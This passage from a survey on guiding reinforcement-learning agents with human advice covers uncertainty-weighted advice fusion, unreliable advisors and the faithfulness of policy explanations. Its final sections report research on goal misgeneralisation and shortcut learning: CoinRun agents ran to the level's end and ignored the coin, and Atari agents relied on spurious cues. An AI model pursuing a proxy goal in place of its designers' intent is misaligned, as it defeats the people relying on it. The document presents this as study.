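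2. The robot then learns by ordinary deep Q-learning. In every second episode, the system adjusts each direction a that the robot proposes by adding φ(s,a), and repeats this until the adjustments become negligible or reach a fixed number. The robot walks in the adjusted direction, and the result goes into the replay buffer. After a certain number of episodes this guidance stops.

If the robot proposes 90° and the right direction is 30°, three accurate corrections are enough. Because φ also makes predictions for situations the advisor never judged, a few hundred answers can guide thousands of steps.

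Without guidance, the robot hardly learned the task, since it received a reward only at the goal. With 350 to 500 answers, it learned successfully. Right-or-wrong feedback took nearly ten times as many labels. Demonstrations took only 50 to 100, but Schiavi and colleagues think this was because simply walking towards the goal works well here. In a harder task, a simplified game of billiards, relative feedback did at least as well as the same number of demonstrations and reduced training by about a third.

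A program gave the feedback in these comparisons. For the final test, Schiavi and colleagues gave 500 answers themselves in less than 40 minutes. They used these answers to train a policy in simulation, then put it on a real ANYmal robot, which got through several obstacle courses with minor scrapes. They describe this test only qualitatively and give no success rate.

They also used φ to correct a policy after training, without changing its weights. The table shows how often the simulated robot reached its goal and how often it collided with something.

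| Situation | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Original conditions** | 93% | 2% |
| **Distance sensor rotated by 15°** | 72% | 24% |
| **Same fault, with 500 answers** | 82% | 15% |
| **New building with narrow corridors** | 68% | 4% |
| **New building, corrections up to 60°** | 65% | 8% |
| **New building, corrections up to 180°** | 61% | 21% |

Relative feedback recovered about half of the performance lost to the faulty sensor. In the new building it lowered performance, although a planning program that could change directions by up to 180° raised success to 93%. The feedback network had learned to make small changes to roughly suitable actions and could not replace a strategy that no longer worked. However, this use of φ leaves the original policy intact, so an engineer can switch off a harmful correction.

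### When the trainers are not the researchers

For *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues recruited 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithm. Each participant watched an agent and moved a mouse up and down a scale to show how well it was doing, which gave a rating at every step instead of an occasional click. The system shifted the ratings by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and added them to the rewards from the game. Because the ratings are not potential-based, the guarantee that reward shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged does not apply.

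The participants gave feedback for 10 minutes in each of three tasks: a version of Bowling, finding a treasure in a maze, and catching an opponent in a game of hide-and-seek. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the other two tasks, the 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests trained agents whose success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without feedback. These agents also matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. The average success rate across all 50 trainers was also well above that of the unguided agent, and up to 40 percentage points above that of an improved version of Deep TAMER.

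After the first 10 minutes, a *simulated trainer*, a network trained to predict the participant's ratings from the state and the action, took over for another 10. This spares people a tiring job, but it assumes that a person would always give the same action in the same state the same rating, which the experiment with the virtual dog contradicts. The simulated trainer would not become stricter as the agent improves, as a real trainer would. Zhang, Ji and colleagues checked its predictions on some new episodes, and they list as an open question for explainable learning how it interprets the agent's behaviour.

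In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), an agent searches for an injured person in a building with a radiation leak, and a trainer tells it "up", "down", "left" or "right". The agent obeys at once and keeps going that way for several steps, as if someone had pushed it. It also stores the instruction for every state it passes through, and newer instructions replace older ones. Where it has no instruction, it chooses by Bayesian Q-learning. Krening and Feigh also asked 24 participants how frustrating the training had been, because success rates do not show whether people would want to use a system again.

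Each participant also trained an agent with the policy-shaping method of Griffith and colleagues, by praising or criticising its actions. Participants found the Newtonian agent less frustrating (p = 0.0046), more intelligent and much clearer in how it used their input. It also earned more reward after less training time, with about the same number of remarks. The two agents differed in the kind of advice they took as well as in their algorithms, so part of the difference may be that people prefer giving instructions to judging actions.

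Nobody explained the agent's policy to the participants, but it seemed clear to them because the agent immediately did what they said. That clarity depends on a dictionary with one entry per state. As with the look-up tables for persistent advising, a camera image would almost never match an entry. GUIDE handles images, but its trainers see only a gradual change in behaviour and cannot tell which of their ratings caused it.

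Krening and Feigh also show that testing with a simulated advisor can lead researchers to reject a setting that suits people better. When a program gave instructions on 20% of steps, the agent that followed each instruction for five steps ended up with a worse policy than the agent that followed it for one. The five-step agent spent many episodes walking into walls because no new instruction happened to come, whereas a person would have noticed and given one. With just two well-chosen instructions, "down" and then "right", the same agent completed the task by the shortest route in every episode.

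### How far guidance gets without explanation

These results make a good case against the conjecture that limited explainability prevents sound guidance. In GUIDE, untrained people improved agents while seeing only their behaviour. The update rules in COACH and DPG need a network's gradients, which a computer can calculate without anyone knowing what the network has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues add an argument from animal training. People have taught dogs to guide the blind and animals to find mines without being able to read the animals' brains.

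The argument works best when the trainer can learn enough from the agent's behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a trainer would have to see the learner's policy to give exactly the right feedback. In practice, the trainer estimates the policy by watching the learner, which is why Deep COACH gives up random actions. Watching can substitute for explanation only in the situations the trainer sees. CueLearner's policy reached the goal 93% of the time in its familiar surroundings and 68% in the new building, and a trainer who watched it only in the familiar surroundings would not have discovered the difference. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) similarly criticises recent robot systems that learn from human intervention for not explicitly considering whether a policy still works when the scene looks different. A policy can also succeed in the training task for the wrong reason, in which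 case its success is not evidence that it has learned what the advisor meant.

The evidence about human trainers is also thin.

| System | What represents the policy | Who gave the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **DPG** | Network | A program |
| **COACH** | Linear function | One co-author |
| **Deep COACH** | Network | Two of the authors |
| **CueLearner** | Network | A program, and the researchers in the last test |
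| **GUIDE** | Network | 50 participants |
| **Newtonian Action Advice** | Table | Programs, then 24 participants |

GUIDE is the only study here in which outsiders trained a network. Tests in which a program gives the advice can show that a learning rule uses correct advice efficiently, but a program does not get tired, change its standards or misunderstand what the agent is doing, as a person might. Researchers who train their own system know which kinds of feedback it handles well. Arumugam and colleagues say they wanted to show what is possible, not that most users would succeed.

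None of these six studies gives the same advice to a tabular agent and a network agent, which would most directly test what the network changes. Deep COACH comes closest, because Arumugam and colleagues also trained the original COACH with a linear policy on the output of the same encoder. The simpler linear policy was harder to guide. It often failed to find the gold block, and sometimes became so fixed on one action that no feedback could change it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy, however, because the linear agent also lacked the replay of feedback and used a different optimiser. Its inputs also came from a neural network, so its weights would not have been easy to read.

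The large Frozen Lake would allow a cleaner test because both a table with 576 entries and a small network can represent its policy. The table-based and network-based agents could start from the same probabilities, receive the same 28 ratings of the holes and the goal, and then train for 10,000 episodes. Comparing their probabilities before the advice, after it and at the end of training would show how much of the advice each agent kept and how far it spread to other cells, without requiring an explanation of the network.

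## Weighing advice against the network's confidence

Advice should count for more when the agent knows less. A designer therefore needs to measure what the agent knows, and action probabilities are not enough for this. Before training, the car on the Frozen Lake makes each of its four moves with probability 0.25. After thousands of episodes, it may still do so in a cell where all four moves are equally good. Advice should have a large effect in the first case and very little in the second, but the opinion fusion of Dagenais and David treats them alike because it gives every policy entry an uncertainty of 0.

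### An untrained policy with u = 1

The alternative is to start the policy with the opinion (0, 0, 1, 0.25), which means that the agent knows nothing and 0.25 is only a base rate. The earlier rating of +2 for the goal has the opinion (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.25). Under the same fusion formulas, harmony is now 0.5 and conflict is 0. The fused belief and uncertainty are both 0.5, so the entry becomes 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, compared with 0.40 when the policy had u = 0. A rating of −2 moves the entry to 0.125 instead of 0.143. After normalising, the entry for the recommended move is 0.455 instead of 0.348, and the entry for the move into the hole is 0.143 instead of 0.16.

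A policy with u = 1 contributes nothing to the fusion, so the result is the advisor's opinion. Unlike the original method, this distinguishes an informed advisor who thinks the chances are even from one who knows nothing. The first moves the entry to 0.5, and the second leaves it at 0.25.

The rating scale also has a flaw. A neutral rating of 0, given with certainty, doubles a move's entry in the policy, while a rating of −1 has no effect at any level of uncertainty. This happens because a neutral rating means a 50% chance that the move is beneficial, but the policy starts with a 25% chance of choosing it. A base rate of 0.5 would fix this, because a neutral rating would then change nothing, and normalising would still turn four equal entries into 0.25 each.

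### Estimating what a network knows

The policy's uncertainty should fall from 1 as the agent learns. The measure has to capture *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and shrinks with more evidence, rather than randomness in the outcomes, which more data can't remove.

An ensemble like the one in FRESH can also measure a policy's uncertainty by how much several policy networks disagree. Suppose four networks give "down" the probabilities 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is 0.25, the same as if all four had given 0.25, but the disagreement shows that this average is based on little knowledge. *Dropout* provides a similar measure with one network by randomly switching off some of its units and comparing the outputs over several runs. Both methods require extra computation.

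*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports tests in which epistemic uncertainty behaved as it should, falling as the training set grew and rising considerably on test images far from the training data. Policy networks have an extra problem, however. If untrained networks all start with nearly equal action probabilities, their disagreement is lowest when it should be highest, because they agree on 0.25 before any of them has learned anything.

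*Evidential* networks avoid running several models. For each of K options the network outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more, and the uncertainty follows from the total:

S = Σ(e_k + 1), b_k = e_k/S, u = K/S.

Since S equals the total evidence plus K, the beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1, as subjective logic requires. With a base rate of 1/K, the probability of option k is b_k + u/K = (e_k + 1)/S. The same conversion is standard for counted evidence. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses it to track how reliably a component such as an object detector works in different conditions. The paper also describes how each opinion corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities.

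To fuse advice about one move, the designer treats evidence for the other three as disbelief in that one. The table shows an entry before normalising, when the agent has equal evidence for all four moves and the advice has u = 0.5.

| Evidence for each move | Policy's u | Before advice | After +2 | After −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.538 | 0.133 |
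| **9** | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.434 | 0.141 |
| **Unlimited** | 0 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.143 |

The probability before advice is the same in every row, but a recommendation has less effect as the evidence grows. Dagenais and David's method corresponds to the last row, even for an agent that has never moved. An evidential network could supply the other rows for a camera image, where a table of counts is useless. In principle, this extends opinion fusion from tables to networks, although the designer would still have to train the network's shared weights to produce the fused result.

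It is less clear what should count as evidence for a move. Evidential networks come from classification, where every training example has a correct label. A reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards, which do not identify the right move. If the designer counts only successful episodes, an agent that has fallen into the same hole a hundred times still has no evidence about it. If every visit counts, the agent becomes certain of moves just because it has repeated them. The value of u depends on this choice even if the network works perfectly.

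### Does evidential uncertainty track missing knowledge?

Evidential networks may not work as intended even in classification. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analyse the formulas that engineers use to train them. For several common versions, they prove that training pushes the evidence towards a fixed target:

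e_k = p_k/λ,

where p_k is the true probability of option k and λ is a setting that the engineer chooses. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total evidence approaches 1/λ and the uncertainty approaches

u = K/(K + 1/λ).

This formula does not include the amount of training data. With four options, λ = 0.1 gives an uncertainty of 0.29 and λ = 0.01 gives 0.04, whether the network has seen a thousand examples or a million. The original evidential method from 2018 also has a fixed target, though not one with such a simple formula.

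The proof describes ideal training, so Shen and colleagues also trained networks on samples of different sizes. Accuracy rose with more data, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. They conclude that these networks work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because the networks can learn to give high evidence for familiar images and low evidence for strange ones. That could still help a car detect that its camera shows something new, but it would not show whether the car has learned to drive there.

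*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a wide range of methods. Their uncertainty measures can rank inputs from less to more uncertain, but the values have no reliable meaning. This is a serious objection to using them in opinion fusion, because the calculation uses the value of u, not just its rank.

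*Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) finds that evidential models cannot learn from examples to which they assign zero evidence, and proposes an extra training term to correct this. The problem matters for agents that need advice because they often assign zero evidence to the situations they face.

Shen and colleagues propose a remedy that returns to ensembles. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This network's uncertainty does fall with more data, and the network did almost best at both detecting unfamiliar images and identifying its own mistakes. The method requires training all the other networks first.

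All of these tests used a fixed set of images. A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, and what it collects depends on its policy, so all subsets of its experience may lack the same regions. Networks trained on those subsets might then agree about a missing region only because they generalise in the same way. The evidence from image classification therefore justifies distrusting a standard evidential u, but does not show that the remedy would work for a policy.

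*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) instead runs alongside a network and attaches an opinion to every input, weight and unit. During training, it derives trust in the weights from the size of their updates and how far the training labels can be trusted. For each prediction, it combines trust in the input with trust in the weights along the path the computation took.

If the system were applied to advice, labels from an advisor of doubtful reliability would lower the trust in the weights they helped to shape. In Ouattara and colleagues' experiments, it flagged accurate predictions that relied on weights learned from corrupted data, which a measure of accuracy alone would miss. However, its trust assessment reflects whether reliable evidence supports a prediction, which Ouattara and colleagues state is not the probability that the prediction is correct. A designer therefore cannot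 simply insert it into a formula for whether a move is beneficial. Someone must also supply the initial trust in the inputs and labels, and the system does not account for how strongly each weight influences the result.

### Asking for advice when uncertain

An agent can also use its uncertainty, u, to decide when to ask for help. The simplest rule is to ask when u is above a threshold and the advisor has time left. Suppose that on the large lake every visit to a cell adds one unit of evidence and the threshold is 0.2. After n visits, u is 4/(4 + n), so the agent asks only on its first 16 visits to a cell. With 116 cells that are neither holes nor the goal, it can make at most 1,856 requests. Since 10,000 successful episodes take at least 220,000 moves, the advisor would have to answer on less than 1% of moves.

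An agent that sees through a camera cannot count visits to an image, so it would need a network to estimate u. If an evidential network's uncertainty settles at 0.04 on familiar-looking images, an agent that asks for advice only when uncertainty exceeds 0.2 will not ask about them, even if it has learned little. Asking about the most uncertain 5% of states would be safer because it uses only the ranking, which Jürgens and colleagues' objection does not affect. Evidential networks may therefore be better suited to choosing which states to ask about than to weighting the advice.

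No rule of this kind helps when the network is confidently wrong. In the earlier example of a policy with two weights, advice to move right in state A also raised the probability of "right" to 0.69 in state B, where the move might be fatal. Several copies of this policy trained on the same advice would all give 0.69, and because they agree, the agent would not ask for advice. An explanation could help by showing the advisor that the choice in B depends on a feature it shares with A. The agent could also ask about a small random sample of the decisions it is sure of. This requires no explanation, but a rare mistake can take a long time to find. If the network is wrong in one state out of a thousand, the advisor will have to check about a thousand decisions on average to find a mistake.

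An agent can also decide when to request advice based on what the advisor has already covered. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) uses the novelty of the advice as its criterion. An agent that is confident in a poor route it taught itself could still request advice about that route, because the advice would be new.

### When the advisor is unreliable

How much weight advice deserves also depends on the advisor's reliability. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that even a small proportion of bad advice can considerably damage learning, and that the best performers are not always the best teachers. Trainers who specialised in one successful route had learned little about states away from it, where beginners often end up. One remedy in the experiments was an "obedience" setting that lets the learner disregard some of the advice. This reduced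 the harm from mistakes, but a learner that ignores advice at random loses good advice at the same rate as bad.

A designer can do better by estimating each advisor's accuracy. Suppose someone checks an advisor's labels and finds r right and s wrong. In subjective logic, the opinion that the next label will be right has belief b = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief d = s/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty u = 2/(r + s + 2). With a base rate of 0.5, the estimated accuracy is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). This estimate could serve as C in Advise, which multiplies an action's weight by C/(1 − C) for each net "right" label.

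- An advisor nobody has checked has an estimated accuracy of 0.5 and a factor of 1, so the advice has no effect.
- With 8 out of 10 labels right, the estimate is 0.75 and the factor is 3.
- With 80 out of 100 right, the estimate is 0.79 and the factor is 3.9, close to the 4 for an advisor known to be right 80% of the time.

Here uncertainty about the advisor really does reduce the weight of the advice. But someone has to know which labels were right.

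*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tries to do without such checks by learning how far to trust each expert while also learning a reward model from the experts' preferences. Trust should become positive for a reliable expert, near zero for one who answers at random, and negative for one who systematically gives the opposite answer, so that the system can reverse those answers and use them.

The system judges the experts by the reward, but it also learns the reward from the experts. If the learned reward had the wrong sign, the system would mistake the reliable experts for hostile ones, and vice versa. This follows if trust multiplies the difference in reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, because reversing the signs of both leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Trust did separate the experts correctly in the experiments, but the preferences alone cannot guarantee this. A few answers from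 someone the designer already trusts would show which sign is correct.

How accurate advice must be depends on what happens when it is wrong. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) trained tabular Q-learning agents on a 10-by-10 grid where the goal moved every 10 episodes. Five teachers each specialised in one goal, and the agent consulted the teacher for the current goal. Learning failed if the teachers were available less than 60% of the time or right less than 60% of the time, but Mesto and Cruz tested these rates only in steps of 20 percentage points, so the thresholds could lie anywhere between 40% and 60%. Wrong advice was always the worst possible move, and the agent followed all the advice it received, so a teacher who makes ordinary mistakes would probably do less harm.

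### Several advisors

The simplest way to combine advice from several teachers is a majority vote. In *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016), the agent asks all the teachers when it first reaches a state and stores the most popular action, so all of them must be available. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) leaves the problem to future work and suggests either a vote or a learned score for each teacher.

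Taking a majority vote helps if the teachers are usually right and make independent mistakes. If three such teachers each judge a move correctly 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If two of them copy the third, the majority is right only 80% of the time. If the teachers are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 35%.

The agent could instead choose one teacher by results, but its choice would then depend on how it measures them. In a second experiment, Mesto and Cruz's agent chose the teacher with the highest total of past rewards. All five teachers now had the same fixed goal, but had trained with different goal rewards and step penalties. The agent chose the "conservative" teacher, which had the lowest goal reward, 93.16% of the time. Mesto and Cruz interpret this as a preference for caution, and suggest that step penalties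 dominate the totals early in training.

The rewards do not fit that explanation well. The conservative teacher had a goal reward of 5 and a penalty of 0.05 per step, while another had a goal reward of 10 and a penalty of 0.01. An agent trying to avoid penalties should have preferred the second teacher, which also offered the larger reward. The selection rule may explain the choice instead. A teacher's total can grow only when the agent consults that teacher, so an early success can lead the agent to keep choosing the same one. The teachers also differed in where they started and how much they explored during training. The result gives more reason to doubt ranking teachers by total reward than to believe that agents prefer caution.

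Agreement between teachers can also be misleading. In *The Consensus Paradox* (Mesto and Cruz, 2026), four expert teachers guided an agent through a grid world in which the goal changed. The methods that produced the most agreement had the lowest success rate, 32.3%, while choosing a teacher at random achieved 34.5%. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to weighting votes by confidence, which gave more influence to teachers who were confident in outdated knowledge.

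The difference is only 2.2 percentage points, and the correlation between disagreement and performance was 0.277, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. That correlation is too weak to make disagreement a good sign in general. But the result shows that a confident majority can be worse than no selection at all, because one change in the task can make several teachers wrong at once. Opinion fusion has the same weakness because it treats advisors as independent. A designer who expects the task to change could record when each piece of advice was given and raise its u with age, so that old advice loses influence even if every teacher still agrees with it.

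## What explanations of a network policy show, and how reliable they are

A network that is confidently wrong will not request advice, so the advisor has to find its mistakes another way. An explanation of the policy could help by predicting what the agent will do in situations the advisor has not watched, or by identifying the features that determine its choice. It could also show whether the agent follows earlier advice for the reason the advisor intended. If the car never moves right from [2,2] after a warning about the hole there, the advisor cannot tell from watching it in that cell whether it has learned to avoid holes or only to avoid that move.

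### Five ways to explain a policy

A *saliency map* shows which features of the input influence a decision. One way to make one is to change part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Suppose the car is in [2,2] and its network gives "right" a probability of 0.05. A program blurs one small patch of the camera image and runs the network again. If blurring the hole raises the probability to 0.30 and blurring bare ice raises it only to 0.06, the hole appears bright on the map and the ice dark. The map does not show what the network uses the hole for. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) also point out in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that blurring produces images the environment would never generate, so the network's response to them may mean little.

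A *counterfactual state* is an altered version of the current state in which the agent would act differently. Such states can help an advisor check whether the agent has adopted advice for the right reason. Atrey and colleagues mention a system by Matthew Olson and others that uses a generative network to produce them for Atari games. For the car, the result might be the same picture without the hole, in which the car drives right. That would suggest the car learned what the advisor meant. If removing a shadow beside the hole had the same effect, the car would have learned something else. But each counterfactual tests only one change, and Retzlaff and colleagues note that understanding a complex model takes many of them.

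A *policy summary* is a selection of short scenes from the agent's behaviour that helps an advisor predict what it will do elsewhere. A program can choose the scenes by finding states where the best action has a much higher estimated value than the worst. On the lake, a scene from [2,2] would be a good choice, because one move leads towards the goal and another into the hole. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) classes such summaries as *global* explanations, which describe the whole policy, whereas *local* explanations explain single decisions. It also describes a way for users to request scenes that answer their own questions. If the agent's value estimates are wrong, a summary based on them can leave out a dangerous state.

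*Reward decomposition* keeps a separate value for each part of the reward. If the advice was given as a reward, these values show how much the advice determines a choice. Suppose the designer gives the car a one-time bonus of 0.1 for entering [2,2], and the car is now in [2,1].

| Move from [2,1] | Value from the goal | Value from the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
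| **Down** | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

Both moves lead to the goal equally fast, so the car goes right only because of the advice. But the designer has to separate the parts of the reward before training, and in a deep agent each of these values is a network's estimate.

A *surrogate* is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the network. A program records what the network does in many states and fits the tree to these examples. The advisor can then read rules such as "if there is a hole to the right, go down" and use them to predict the network's behaviour in new situations.

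### What a fidelity score leaves out

The predictions are only as good as the surrogate's *fidelity*, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action. A surrogate with high fidelity can still make serious errors. Suppose a car has to brake on 5% of its steps and its network brakes on exactly those steps. A surrogate whose only rule is "never brake" would have a fidelity of 95%, because it agrees with the network on all the other steps.

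Small disagreements also add up. The shortest route across the large lake takes 22 moves. If a surrogate matches the network with a probability of 0.95 at each step, independently of the others, it will match the network along the whole route only 32% of the time. A designer could give more weight to disagreements where the wrong action does more harm, which would expose the missing rule about braking, but this would require reliable estimates of that harm.

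Fidelity also depends on the conditions in which it is measured. *xSRL* (2024), which presents a method for explaining how safe an agent's decisions are, reports that action fidelity fell to 42.8% for one agent under attack. An advisor most needs to predict an agent's behaviour in unusual conditions like these.

People may also understand a surrogate perfectly without understanding the network. In the SILVER study, 30 participants with some training in reinforcement learning used a decision tree to work out which action it would choose in scenes from Ms. Pac-Man. This tested whether they could read the tree, not whether the tree describes the network. The tree played better than the PPO policy, so the two must have acted differently at least some of the time.

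### Testing the claims people make from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, all from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. They then tested three hypotheses of their own in versions of the Atari games Breakout and Amidar that let them edit the game's state as well as its pixels.

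In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can reach the top rows. Saliency maps are often bright around the tunnel, but this is poor evidence that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels in general and aim at them. If it had, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel was less salient when it was on the left than when it was on the right.

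In saliency maps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, randomised it, repeatedly reset it to zero or made it count down. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one of the results were statistically insignificant. They also moved enemies closer to the player and further away, to test the impression that enemies become brighter as they approach. This had almost no effect on the enemies' brightness.

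These experiments covered one type of agent, two games and three hypotheses, so they do not show how often saliency maps mislead people. The Amidar map was partly right that the score mattered to the agent, since changing the score made the agent play worse. But the map did not show what the agent used the score for, or how much depended on it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore possible explanations, and then testing those explanations.

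### Checking explanations against the policy

More recent work usually tests explanations by running the policy. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common procedure, in which researchers remove the features that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much worse the agent performs. A large drop counts as high fidelity. They can also remove the supposedly unimportant features, which should make little difference. The Amidar map might well pass such a test, since interfering with the score hurts the agent, but an advisor would still not know why it does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises recent evaluation frameworks for concentrating on feature importance and neglecting other matters, such as whether the policy generalises.

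Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, set a harder test, where an explanation must predict what the policy will do in a changed situation. They trained three policies to play Crafter, an open-world game. One earned extra reward for progress towards diamonds, another earned it for collecting items, and the third lost reward for attacking monsters. Their benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game state and a question, such as why the agent is making a pickaxe instead of a sword.

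A language model answers the question, usually using feature-importance scores, counterfactual states, policy summaries and edited game states. The evaluator, another language model, derives five predictions from the answer. Each prediction pairs a change to the state with the action that the policy should then take. A program makes the change, runs the policy and checks whether the prediction was right.

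| What the evaluator received | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw output of the explanation tools** | 20% | 0.26 |
| **Answer from a language model without tools** | 14% | 0.99 |
| **Answer from a language model with tools** | 17% | 0.99 |
| **The same, after the model reconsidered its draft** | 18% | 0.96 |
| **The same, after checking claims against the policy** | 46% | 0.97 |

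The tools hardly improved on what a language model could guess from general knowledge of the game. Its answers were equally fluent with or without the tools, so an advisor could not have told from the writing which answers to trust.

The large improvement came when the system, called FAX, split a draft into separate claims and tested the doubtful ones. To test a claim that the agent made the pickaxe because it needed iron, for example, FAX can remove the iron-related features from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim. Only asking the language model to reconsider its draft did not help.

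The 46% does not mean that 46% of the statements in an explanation are true. The predictions differ from one explanation to the next, so a vague or simple explanation may be tested on easier predictions. FAX also has an advantage because it checks its claims in much the same way as the benchmark scores them. The systems that wrote and evaluated the explanations used the same language model, and no people took part. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a study with human readers is still needed, and that other language models might benefit more or less from the checks.

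An explanation can also predict an action correctly and be wrong about its cause. For robot policies that write out their reasoning, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes *behavioural* faithfulness, which an observer can judge from the reasoning and the action, from *mechanistic* faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to help cause the action. A robot might write "there is a hole on the right, so I will go down" and go down, but have chosen "down" independently of that sentence. Testing for mechanistic faithfulness requires an intervention, for instance changing the written reasoning and checking whether the action changes too.

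### The right action for the wrong reason

An agent can succeed in training for the wrong reason. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of each level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

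This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers meant to reward. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal was correct. A trainer who praised the agent for every coin would not have helped, because the praise would also have fitted both goals.

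Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how little the coin affected an agent's behavior in *CoinRun*. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a policy that kept moving right and jumped at random. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, was promoting its own method, which asks a person to choose between pictures representing two possible goals. After further training with this method, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels.

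Explanations of the CoinRun agent can also mislead because its critic, which estimates the value of each position, and its actor, which chooses the moves, learned different things. Using 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of a level and that the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. A saliency map of the critic reflected this reasonably well, highlighting the wall at the end at least as much as the coin. An advisor who saw the map might conclude that the agent was heading for the wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, even though the critic gave the highest value to the position just before it.

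In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. An advisor who had said "go to the yellow line" would have assumed that the shape mattered.

Such a mistake can be easy to correct once someone knows about it. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. A reliable explanation could show the designer that the coin's position needs to vary.

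Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar weaknesses in agents that play Atari games by simplifying the games. They trained agents on the original games for 200 million frames, or used agents that others had trained, and tested them on the simplified versions without further training. The table gives typical scores in the original game and then the simplified one for two algorithms, including IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm.

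| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pong** | The opponent's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| **Kangaroo** | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| **Boxing** | The player's figure is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| **Frostbite** | The ice floes line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |

In Pong, the PPO agent went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15 when it faced an opponent that was easier to beat. In the original game, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the agent can use the paddle's height to estimate the ball's height. Saliency maps of such agents highlight the ball and both paddles but, as with the score in Amidar, do not show what the agent uses the opponent's paddle for. The agent can therefore appear to be following the whole game properly. A removal test would not correct this impression, because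 hiding the opponent also makes the agent play worse.

*HackAtari* (2024) calls this *shortcut learning*, where a model exploits superficial correlations in its training data, and equates it with goal misgeneralisation. It is useful to distinguish the two, because the CoinRun agent competently pursues the wrong goal, whereas the Pong agent may have the right goal but rely on the wrong clue about where the ball is.

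The other drops in the table have different causes. Training on boxers of only one colour gives a network no basis for treating a red boxer as the same figure. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to rescue a baby kangaroo, but Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritise fighting. Punching monkeys earns points, so this may be a sensible response to the reward. But the agents scored no points in the simplified game, even though they could still earn them by collecting fruit and reaching the baby.

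To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers had about 130 people play 15 of the games. Scores rose in 13 of the simplified versions and fell only in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The participants always played the original first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. It can hardly explain the contrast between people and agents in Pong, because the agents had played far more than any participant.

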